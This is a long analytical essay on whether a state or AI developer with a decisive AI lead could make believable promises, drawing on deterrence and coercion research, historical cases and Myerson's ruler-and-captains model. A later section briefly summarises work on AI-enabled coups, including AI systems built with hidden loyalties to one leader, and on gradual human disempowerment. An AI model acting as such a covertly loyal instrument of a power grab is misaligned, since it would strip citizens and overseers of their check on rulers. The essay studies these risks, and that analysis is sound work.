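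An attack also has to work the first time. If it depends on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is about 37%. Better AI could raise the odds at each step, but Fearon argues that nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so a leader couldn't reliably know the odds. Lalwani imagines an AI system that reports the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. She doubts that a president would fully believe the report, let alone risk the country on it.

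The threatened state would also respond, perhaps by building decoys, moving its missiles more often or taking more of its command systems off computer networks. Fearon suggests that it might even smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory, which would make missile defence much less useful. These measures could preserve deterrence but make the world more dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that a state afraid of losing contact with its forces might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, which would raise the risk of an accident.

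Much of the disagreement is about speed. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could undo the protection that mutual deterrence has given since the late 1950s. A paper from OpenAI illustrates how this might happen at sea. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 the technology would be far beyond what navies had planned for, while new American missile submarines were still entering service. This is a thought experiment, and faster research could also help to hide submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani nevertheless accept that if AI improves faster than a rival can adapt, there may be periods when the rival's weapons are vulnerable. The rival may not notice, because the leader could be using AI to analyse data it already collects.

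Governments also disagree with many academics about how much retaliation would be too much. On the classic academic view, destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The US government has long considered it worth trying to limit its losses to two cities instead of 20. A leader who took this view might feel secure enough to break a promise well before AI made a perfect first strike possible. That would be an enormous gamble. AI seems unlikely to give any state a reliable way to disarm a major nuclear power unless progress is extremely fast and the other side adapts slowly.

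This protects nuclear states' survival better than their agreements. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more has an advantage. China might accept a very high risk to prevent an invasion, but it would find it much harder to convince anyone that it would risk nuclear war over a missed payment from a deal to share the gains from AI. The leading state could therefore break some promises with little risk long before it had a DSA. Countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally would be even more exposed.

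Force is also a limited way to control people. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories in military competition, because the enemy keeps adapting. Winter-Levy adds that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. An AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would avoid both this problem and the nuclear one. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division instead.

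### How long a lead has to last

Even a large lead in AI research takes time to turn into military or economic power. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt human-level AI widely. But another chapter reports that private companies' decisions were changing the competitive balance within weeks or months. If a lead lasts for months but takes years to use, rivals will often catch up before the leader becomes dominant. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think that espionage alone could make any advantage short-lived.

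Self-sustaining progress in AI research could reverse this, because the lead would grow while the state was putting it to use. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, suggest that the early stages of such progress may already be visible in the large role that AI coding agents play in AI engineering. That role shows that AI is contributing to its own development, but not yet that each advance makes the next one come sooner, as in the example of shrinking doubling times. A laboratory whose agents write most of its code may still have to wait for chips, for experiments to finish, or for people to decide what to try next.

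Governments may act on the prospect of dominance before anyone knows whether that prospect is real. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive a race.

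### When a company holds the lead

Forethought describes how a company might in principle become dominant by itself. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps because it automated AI research before its competitors and then bought most of the available chips. It would also need more factories and machines than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. A company that started with $1 trillion worth and doubled it every month would pass that total in nine months. If it doubled its stock only once a year, it would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's stock didn't grow. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI. It later decided that faster growth was more plausible than it had thought, but it still considers a company unlikely to become dominant this way.

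The company's government would have years, or at least months, to notice the company's lead, and it would have strong security reasons to intervene. It could buy the company's systems for its armed forces, regulate what the company may sell, or take control of data centres on its territory. Patell and Guest cite US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as evidence that procurement has begun. They also think governments and AI companies may become more closely involved with each other. A company could try to prevent a takeover by making the state depend on it, but the state would have a share in the company's lead until that succeeded.

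Foreign governments may see an American company's AI as an extension of American state power, whether or not it is. Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities this way after its AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, according to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. They had reason to be cautious, because if an American developer promises a foreign country lasting access to its AI, that country also has to rely on every future US government to let the developer keep its word.

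## Why the power to coerce does not make a promise believable

A dominant state could force weaker states to keep their side of an agreement, but this power would not make its own promises more believable, and might make them less so. The argument has five steps:

1. The strong party can punish the weak party for breaking an agreement.
2. No one can punish the strong party for breaking it.
3. At some point, the strong party will gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.
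4. Coercion therefore binds only the weak party, and the strong party will defect once that pays.
5. The weak party can foresee this, so it may refuse the agreement or resist from the start.

The weak party might still sign an agreement that it fully expects the strong party to break if it has no better alternative. The argument also matters only when the strong party wants something it can't take, such as a rival's decision to shut down an AI programme that the rival could otherwise hide.

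### Every threat includes a promise

A threat works only if its target also believes the assurance that complying will prevent the punishment. In Schelling's example from *Arms and Influence* (1966), a man who hears "One more step and I shoot" has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way.

A weak state facing a demand can reason in the same way. Suppose that giving in would cost it s, and that punishment would cost it h. It expects punishment with probability t if it refuses and with probability r even if it complies. Refusing then costs it th on average and complying costs it s + rh, so it complies only if:

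s < (t − r)h

The right-hand side is the harm the weak state can expect to avoid by complying. In the table below, it always loses 30 by meeting the demand.

| Chance of punishment if it refuses | Chance of punishment if it complies | Cost of punishment | Harm avoided by complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 40 | complies |
| 90% | 70% | 100 | 20 | refuses |
| 90% | 20% | 100 | 70 | complies |
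| 90% | 70% | 200 | 40 | complies |

The threat in the second row is far more credible than in the first, but the weak state refuses because complying would do little to protect it. It complies in the third row because the assurance is better, and in the fourth because the punishment is worse. Greater strength tends to raise all three quantities, because a stronger state is more willing to act on a threat, can do more harm, and is more likely to make further demands. Whether a stronger state gets its way more often depends on which of these grows fastest.

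Punishing someone who has already given in usually has some downside for the punisher, so many scholars assumed it would not happen. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) gives several reasons why it might. A government may want to make an example of someone. After Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even after the crew's release. A government may also have other grievances. South African leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway.

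A government can also lose control over whether its promise is kept. When a British garrison surrendered to the French at Fort William Henry in 1757, France's Native allies rejected the terms and attacked the retreating column. Sometimes the concession itself gives a state's enemies a reason to attack, as when the state admits to a secret weapons programme.

Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the assurance less credible, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Iraq's leaders concluded during the 1990s that no amount of cooperation with weapons inspectors would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to defy the inspectors. Pauly thinks coercers can often reduce the problem by attaching a separate punishment to each demand, keeping likely spoilers out of the talks,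 and showing the target that they already know what it is hiding. But governments rarely give assurances much attention. Pauly counts, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the national security strategies the United States has published since 1987.

### Evidence from threats and survey experiments

American threats have a poor record. Pauly cites counts that put their success rate at 18%, 29% and 31%. In another count he cites, stronger states in general got what they demanded in only 36% of cases. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear threats meant to make another state change its behaviour succeeded 30% of the time.

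These figures do not show that strength is a handicap. Weak states that are willing to concede may do so before anyone threatens them, so the recorded cases would be mostly the difficult ones. Strong states may also demand more. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a study of thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, attributes failures of coercion to the weak states' fears for their survival. A government has good reason to reject a demand that would destroy it, even if it fully believes the assurance.

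Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers an explanation that applies to smaller demands too. A state that gives in may acquire a reputation for weakness, which could invite more demands. Suppose a weak state values a strip of land at 10 and would lose 30 in a failed war. It would hand over the strip if no more demands followed. But if it expects four more demands of the same size, it would lose 50 by giving in every time, and fighting would be better if it deterred the later demands. The strong state could solve this by asking for less or by paying compensation. Sechser argues that powerful states find this harder to get right because they have more trouble judging how much a concession will damage the other side's reputation.

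Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, think the weak state may refuse for a simpler reason: it expects further demands whatever it does, so it might as well keep what it has. They cite later work by Sechser, which found that targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before, or can project its power further, all conditions that make more demands seem likely. However, the data could not show directly that fear of future demands caused the resistance.

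Cebul and colleagues therefore tested the idea with an experiment. In March 2018, they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It threatens to act if the United States refuses, but says it otherwise wants peaceful relations. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

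| What respondents learned | Belief that China would act on its threat (0–4) | Belief that China would stop if the US conceded (0–4) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its agreement with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, as the theory predicts. But the effect on the assurance was less than half as large, and respondents became more willing to concede overall. The experiment supports the claim that power damages assurances, but not the stronger claim that powerful states are worse at getting their way. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent was unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more convincing. Everyone would probably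 already believe the threats of a state close to a decisive strategic advantage, so more power could weaken its assurances while adding little to its threats.

In Cebul and colleagues' experiment, a record of restraint helped a strong China about as much as a weak one, and it did not make China's threats less believable. This is encouraging for a powerful state that wants others to trust it. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then spent years reassuring Germany's neighbours. His restraint delayed an alliance between France and Russia, but his successors undid his work. The experiment used only one imaginary crisis, so it can't show how much trust would survive a change as large as the arrival of powerful AI. The respondents were members of the public, although Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to reason in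 the same direction and found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers.

They also suggest why scholars neglected assurances for so long. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, so neither had much reason to doubt that the other would hold back if left alone. American assurances became harder to believe after the Soviet Union collapsed.

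### What a nuclear monopoly could not compel

The first step of the argument, that the strong party can punish the weak one, is open to doubt. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

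The order of these steps mattered because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs and a large say in when the system was ready. If the Americans had then changed their minds, the Soviet Union would have been more exposed than before. Soviet diplomats proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then arrange controls. Under that plan, the United States would have had to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949.

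The Baruch Plan fits the last step of the argument, since the weaker side refused a deal that depended on the stronger side keeping its promises later. But mistrust may not have caused the refusal, because Stalin had already ordered a large effort to build a bomb and might have rejected any plan that stopped it. The episode is better evidence of the limits of coercion. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet programme, partly because the early arsenal was small and an attack would have meant another war in Europe. A state with a lead in AI could also fail to stop its rivals if they can hide their work or make it dangerous to punish them.

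### Whether anyone can punish the strong party

A state that no one can defeat may still lose its reputation if it breaks a promise. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) used a survey experiment with 1,515 American adults to test how much credibility such a state loses. Respondents read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. The build-up was the same in both versions, so any difference in responses came from the broken commitment. This design improves on the Vietnam story used by Cebul and colleagues, in which China broke its word and behaved more aggressively at the same time.

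Learning of the broken commitment reduced respondents' belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The drop was only 0.16 points for Japan, an American ally. Support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the country fell significantly in only three of eight comparisons. So people forgive allies more easily, and they may keep dealing with a country whose promises they doubt.

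This punishment is probably too weak to restrain a dominant power. Patell and Guest add that American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.

Libya's disarmament is a useful test because the stronger parties, the United States and Britain, managed to make their assurance believable. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the two countries, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials later credited the invasion of Iraq with his decision. Vice President Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein.

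Pauly shows that the threat was not enough by itself. Libya kept importing nuclear equipment for months after the invasion. The deal was almost complete when Saddam's capture nearly ended the talks, because Qaddafi now feared that the Americans would attack him once he admitted to having a weapons programme. Tony Blair spent half an hour on the phone reassuring him, and Libya made its announcement two days later.

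The two governments had also taken practical steps to win his trust. In October they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Qaddafi's son later said this convinced his father they were not looking for a pretext for war. They also kept the talks secret from Israel and from American officials who might have tried to block a deal. Pauly reads this as evidence that assurances were necessary, though most of the testimony comes from American and British participants, and no one knows what happened to the Libyan government's records.

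The promise held for about seven years. The United States lifted most of its sanctions, and in 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other. In 2011, the United States and Britain took part in the air campaign that helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, whom the rebels then killed. Pauly examined several memoirs by people who attended the White House meetings before the intervention and found no sign that any of President Obama's senior advisers had mentioned the 2003 bargain. A few junior staff warned that countries such as Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

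The intervention is an ambiguous example of defection. The governments involved said they were preventing a massacre, and nothing suggests that they had planned in 2003 to disarm Qaddafi and attack him later. It is also unclear whether keeping the programme would have saved him, since Libya was years from a working bomb and some scholars doubt that it would ever have built one. But Qaddafi had worried about being attacked after he disarmed. When new leaders faced a new crisis, they hardly considered the old promise, and Libya had no way to hold them to it.

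Reputation did have some effect afterwards. Iran's supreme leader complained that the Americans went back on their commitments, but Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018 and demanded greater concessions, which Iran refused. Breaking its word hurt the United States because it could not get the next deal it wanted, but this would not hurt a state that no longer needed deals.

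### When the strong party gains by keeping its word

A strong party might prefer willing partners to victims. The economist Mancur Olson made a version of this point in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A bandit who moves from village to village takes everything he finds, but one who settles down and keeps his rivals out does better by taking a regular share, because people produce more if they can keep some of their output. He also has reason to protect them and build roads.

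Suppose a community would produce 100 a year if it kept everything, and its output falls by 1 for each percentage point the ruler takes. A ruler who takes everything gets nothing once people stop working. The best rate for the ruler is 50%, which brings in 25 a year. That rate leaves the community much better off than plunder would, but it does not make the ruler's promises reliable. A ruler who promised to take only 20% would collect 16 a year, and could gain another 9 a year by breaking the promise and taking 50%.

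The ruler's restraint also depends on needing the community's work. Suppose machines produce 50 a year whatever people do, and people produce up to another 50, which shrinks as the rate rises in the same proportion as before. A 50% rate brings in 37.5, while taking everything brings in 50. Once machines account for half or more of potential output in this example, the ruler does best by taking everything. Olson noted that even a settled ruler will plunder if he expects to lose power soon.

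American treaties with Native nations show what can happen when the strong party wants the weak party's property more than its cooperation. The United States ratified about 370 of them before Congress ended the practice in 1871. In 1868, after a costly war with the Lakota and their allies, it signed a treaty in which it gave up several forts and recognised a large Sioux reservation that included the Black Hills. The treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to agree before the Sioux could lose any more land. After an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills in 1874, prospectors rushed in. Congress took the hills in 1877, although only about a tenth of the men had signed an agreement to give them up.

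The promise failed when the land became more valuable and the Sioux could no longer inflict serious losses in response to a breach, as the argument predicts. The treaties give less support to the claim that weaker parties will refuse to sign, since many Native nations signed because the alternatives were worse. Some early treaties also gave them real protection while they could still fight or find European allies. Greed in Washington explains only part of the record of broken treaties, because the federal government often failed to control its own settlers.

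The treaties kept some legal force inside the United States. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux were owed compensation for the Black Hills, with interest, but the Sioux have refused the money and still ask for the land. Domestic courts can give a weak party a remedy that it could never win by force, though in this case the ruling came a century late and did not restore what the treaty had promised.

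The American alliances after 1945 are the best evidence that a dominant power can make believable promises. The United States was far richer than its allies, yet it spent decades defending them instead of exploiting their weakness. G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state can bind itself through institutions that give weaker members a say in decisions and make it harder for the leading state to dominate or abandon them. In return, they accept its leadership, which is easier to maintain than control by force and may last after its power declines.

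NATO, founded in 1949, commits its members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, notes that the United States keeps nuclear weapons in Europe, partly to reassure its allies. Weapons and troops on allied soil make the promise more believable than words alone because any attack there would involve them. The alliance also outlived the Soviet Union, which is hard to explain if fear of a common enemy was all that held it together.

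But the United States never had to choose between its promises and a chance of lasting dominance over everyone. For most of the period it wanted allies against the Soviet Union, and it could not have replaced their territory, armies and trade. Britain and France built nuclear weapons in part because they were unsure that the Americans would always defend them. The institutions also failed to bind the United States when a promise became expensive. In 1971 President Nixon ended the American promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, without first consulting the allies who had relied on it. The alliances show that a much stronger state can keep important promises for a long time while it values what its partners provide, but they are little evidence of how a state that could do without partners would behave.

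### Obedience without an agreement

A weak party may comply with a strong one for decades because it has no choice. This arrangement can be stable, but it does not solve the commitment problem, which requires that each side be able to count on what the other will do. The weak party cannot count on the strong one, which may change the terms whenever it likes.

The Kingdom of Hawaii weakened its position in its next negotiation with the United States by keeping their 1876 trade agreement. Its sugar growers came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Pauly notes, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

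Submission can also be less complete than it looks. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, when American forces had just invaded Iraq, although no one had offered it a credible assurance. Pauly acknowledges that his theory cannot explain this. In terms of the earlier table, Iran feared a punishment so severe that even a small chance of avoiding it justified a concession. But Iran hid part of the programme and moved to research that it could more easily deny. A weak party that complies only out of fear has good reason to keep what it can and wait until the strong party is paying less attention.

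A dominant state with much better surveillance might be able to secure obedience for as long as it kept its lead, without having to make a promise that anyone believed. Before it reaches that point, though, it may need other states to give up weapons or AI programmes that they can still hide or defend. Its assurances matter most at this stage, when the other states also have the strongest reason to ask what will protect them afterwards.

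## Rulers, developers and the people they still depend on

Inside a state, courts enforce most promises, but they rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings. A ruler who commands both can break a promise to a citizen much as a dominant state can break one to a weaker state. Some rulers have still kept burdensome promises for generations, mostly because they needed help that other people could withdraw.

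### Why rulers cannot sell their power for a promise

According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu asks why politics so often doesn't work this way. Under the theorem, if a ruler's policies impoverish a country, the citizens should be able to pay him to give up power, and everyone could be better off.

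Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the ruler takes 40. Under an elected government it would produce 150. The citizens could offer the ruler a pension of 50 a year to step down, and they would have 100 instead of 60. But once he has stepped down, they control the army and the courts, and nothing forces them to pay him. If he keeps command of the army to protect his pension, he can also use it to take whatever he wants. Paying him a lump sum in advance doesn't help either, because he could keep the money and stay in power.

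Acemoglu's explanation is that no one can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment on this idea, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit. This held even when some players could commit more than others, and when players had to redistribute political power to use those options. But the rules of the game enforce commitments in a laboratory, while a country needs people who are willing to enforce them.

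### England after 1688

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He then paid the interest, refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown did not repay them until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why the hope of future loans did little to restrain kings like James. A king whose survival depends on winning a war cares much less about his credit in ten years. Rulers also tended to turn on their lenders when they found new ones. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale.

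In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and put new limits on the Crown. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament represented the wealthy people who lent the money, so the lenders had a say in whether the government repaid them.

North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to these arrangements. Parliament had already removed two kings and could credibly threaten to remove a third. It also granted William enough tax revenue to fight France, which took away much of his motive to cheat. Parliament could not easily behave like the Stuart kings, because only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of both Crown and Parliament.

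| Year | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | no long-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

Interest rates roughly show how much lenders trusted the government. Holland borrowed at 4% around the time of the Revolution. If lenders could earn that safely, a 14% rate would compensate them for about a 9% chance each year of losing everything, and a 6.3% rate for about a 2% chance. The Crown gained a great deal from its new limits. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that limiting itself made the Crown better able to pursue its goals, such as winning wars with France.

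Historians dispute how much of this the Revolution caused. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply with the same main title, find that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Other critics argue that the important reforms came earlier. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that English interest rates did not match the best rates on the Continent until 1730. But he thinks that lenders who distrust a ruler mostly respond by lending less, because a higher rate gives the ruler more reason to default. On that view, the amount lent is a better test than the interest rate, and England's long-term debt rose from nothing in 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715.

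War also increased the government's need to borrow, so part of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Cox has some evidence that the war was not the whole cause. Under James II, Parliament authorised loans worth about 5% of the Crown's income each year, compared with 46% in 1699–1700, after the war with France had ended. Lenders seem to have trusted the new government more than the old one, but it is harder to say which reform earned their trust.

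Cox puts more weight on short-term funding than on Parliament's veto over default. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament gave William the customs revenue for six months, then another six, and only later for several years at a time. About £2.2 million of his yearly income of about £2.9 million could lapse within a year. After discounting for the delay, Cox calculates that Parliament could threaten 69% of William's income, compared with 7% of James's. Parliament also learned to use the threat against ministers, which was much safer than trying to remove a king.

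None of this would have worked if the king could have sent in troops. North and Weingast think that the Crown nearly won its long struggle with Parliament, and might well have won with a standing army. After the Revolution, new laws forbade the king to keep one in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox explains that although these laws couldn't stop an army, they could give the king's opponents more time to organise, because a king who planned to crush Parliament would have to break them early on.

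### Supporters who can act together

A single supporter who goes unpaid can do little to a ruler, even if the ruler would be helpless without any supporters. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a leader who needs captains to fight for him and promises them a share of his income if he wins. After the victory, he would prefer to keep all of it.

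In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler's income is 90 a year. A challenger with 30 captains arrives every five years on average. The ruler needs 30 captains of his own for an even chance of winning, and each will fight only if paid 2.5 a year. Their pay totals 75, leaving the ruler with 15. With future income discounted, this arrangement is worth 100 to him in peacetime.

The ruler's gain from cheating depends on how the captains can respond. If they find out and all refuse to fight next time, he still keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360, so he cheats. If they can depose him at once, cheating is worth nothing and he pays them. Captains who foresee this will join only a ruler they can depose. Myerson calls the body in which supporters meet and judge their leader a court, which is weak if it can only withhold support and strong if it can bring the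 leader down.

A ruler with a weak court can recruit nobody if his rivals have more than about 16 captains. For a ruler who deals with each captain separately, so that none learns how he treats the others, the limit is about 12. An ambitious leader therefore benefits from giving his followers the means to remove him. The gap between the two kinds of court widens when challengers are rare, because a refusal to fight next time matters little if the next fight is far off.

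A court in this sense can be informal. Myerson notes that courtiers may learn of a quarrel just because one of them fails to appear. A ruler can also set up an impressive council that does not constrain him. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, which makes those elites potential challengers.

Ordinary citizens have a harder time acting together because there are so many of them and they want different things. Suppose a ruler tries to take 3 from each of two groups, and resisting uses up 1. If both groups resist, they stop him and lose only 1 each. A group that resists alone fails to stop him and loses 4. Each group should therefore resist only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will join in, so both may submit to a ruler they could easily have stopped together.

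In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast argues that a constitution can help, even if it has no force of its own, by marking the point at which everyone should resist. Each group can then expect the other to see the same violation and respond. Fearon argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) that elections can do the same. People may disagree for years about whether a government is doing badly, but if it cancels a scheduled election, everyone finds out at the same time.

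A ruler can still try to divide the two groups. He might take 3 from one and give 1 of that to the other, which would then lose by resisting. It might resist anyway if it expected to be the next victim, but this isn't guaranteed. In Myerson's account, the essential bargain is between a leader and the supporters who help him win power, and the rest of the population has no part in it. The English settlement also protected wealth holders first, and most of the population had no vote.

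### What AI could replace

These theories all assume that a ruler needs soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. They worry especially about systems built to obey one leader instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems. That group might be government officials, company executives, or both.

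80,000 Hours gives examples of how many people large projects have needed. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Coups can succeed with far fewer, sometimes just a few battalions, but only if the rest of the armed forces do not intervene.

People can lose their influence without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI takes over more of the work, the pressure to serve those interests could weaken, even if no one intends it to.

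*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares such a future to an oil state. Like Olson's ruler with productive machines, a government that gets its income from oil can neglect its people without losing that income. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to be tempted to do the same.

The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence about oil is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and did not find that dependence on oil and minerals generally made them less democratic. Whether a government with such income neglects its citizens seems to depend on the institutions it already has. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so the evidence from oil states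 may understate what AI could change.

Promises could become unsafe even if a leader replaced only some of the people he depends on. Suppose the ruler in Myerson's example acquires machines that will fight for him whatever he has done. For simplicity, assume they cost nothing to run and add nothing to the captains' strength. If he cheats the captains and they revolt, he now has some chance of surviving, and the same chance against each later challenger. Keeping his promise is still worth 100.

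| Chance that the machines alone can defeat a challenge | Value of cheating the captains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 39 |
| 20% | 86 |
| 25% | 113 |
| 50% | 300 |

The ruler does better by cheating once the machines give him about a 23% chance of winning a fight without his supporters, because if he wins he keeps all 90 of his yearly income instead of 15. A more cautious ruler would want better odds, but supporters could still lose their hold on him even when he would probably lose that fight.

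### Which dependence would go first

Rulers would probably stop needing office workers before they stopped needing soldiers. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that companies will automate junior white-collar jobs first and end up with many managers overseeing AI agents. In a government, such workers include the clerks, analysts and lawyers who might question an unlawful order or keep a record of it. Replacing them would attract less attention than building an army of robots, and each step could look like routine cost-cutting.

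Replacing soldiers and police takes machines as well as software. Drones can already do some of their work, but a government still needs people to patrol cities, guard prisoners and repair equipment. Even before it can replace these people, it could reduce its dependence on them by using AI to watch them. Soldiers who fear their private conversations are being monitored will find it harder to organise to refuse orders. In Myerson's terms, each soldier would then be dealing with the ruler alone.

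Taxpayers might stay important for longer. The US federal government gets about 85% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and much of that comes from wages. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. If that happened, the government would still depend on someone for its money, but it would need to please a few companies more than voters. Workers would be in a position rather like that of the lenders Edward I no longer needed.

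A state that ran largely on AI would still need chips and energy. This would constrain its ruler, but it would mainly protect the people who supply the chips and energy. A ruler could pay chip engineers and power station crews generously and neglect everyone else, as some oil states have done. A foreign supplier could demand a high price, or refuse to sell to a government it saw as a threat, but it would have little reason to insist on free elections.

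Legitimacy, a general belief that a government has the right to rule, protects more people. It makes governing easier because most people obey without force. It also matters in a crisis, when military units, regional governments and foreign allies must decide whose orders to accept. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. This protection would weaken as machines took over enforcement, but it might last a long time if no single person controlled all the machines. It could also weaken if elections stopped working well. 80,000 Hours suggests that misinformation and lobbying could distort elections, and that AI might change things too quickly for elections to have much influence.

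Competition between AI developers could slow this down. If several companies have systems of similar quality, a government can replace a company that makes threats, and citizens and opposition parties can buy capable AI of their own. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might make government more transparent and help large numbers of people express what they want. The case for worry is strongest if one developer gets far ahead and AI quickly becomes able to do physical as well as office work. If either takes a long time, people will have more chances to notice what they are losing.

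### Who can restrain a company's leaders

The head of an AI company has much less freedom than a ruler, because courts can enforce the company's contracts and its directors' legal duties, and the government can fine the company or shut down its data centres. This is the main reason to trust a developer's promise more than a government's. The protection lasts as long as officials can understand what the company is doing and can manage without its systems for a while. It also covers only promises that the law recognises, and developers' voluntary safety policies usually give outsiders no grounds to sue.

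Employees have considerable power while their skills are scarce. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had used their power to protect him from the board that was supposed to supervise him. Some may have thought the board was mistaken, but many also held shares whose value depended on the company's success. Myerson's captains, who have similar motives, make the leader keep his promises to them but may not care what he has promised anyone else.

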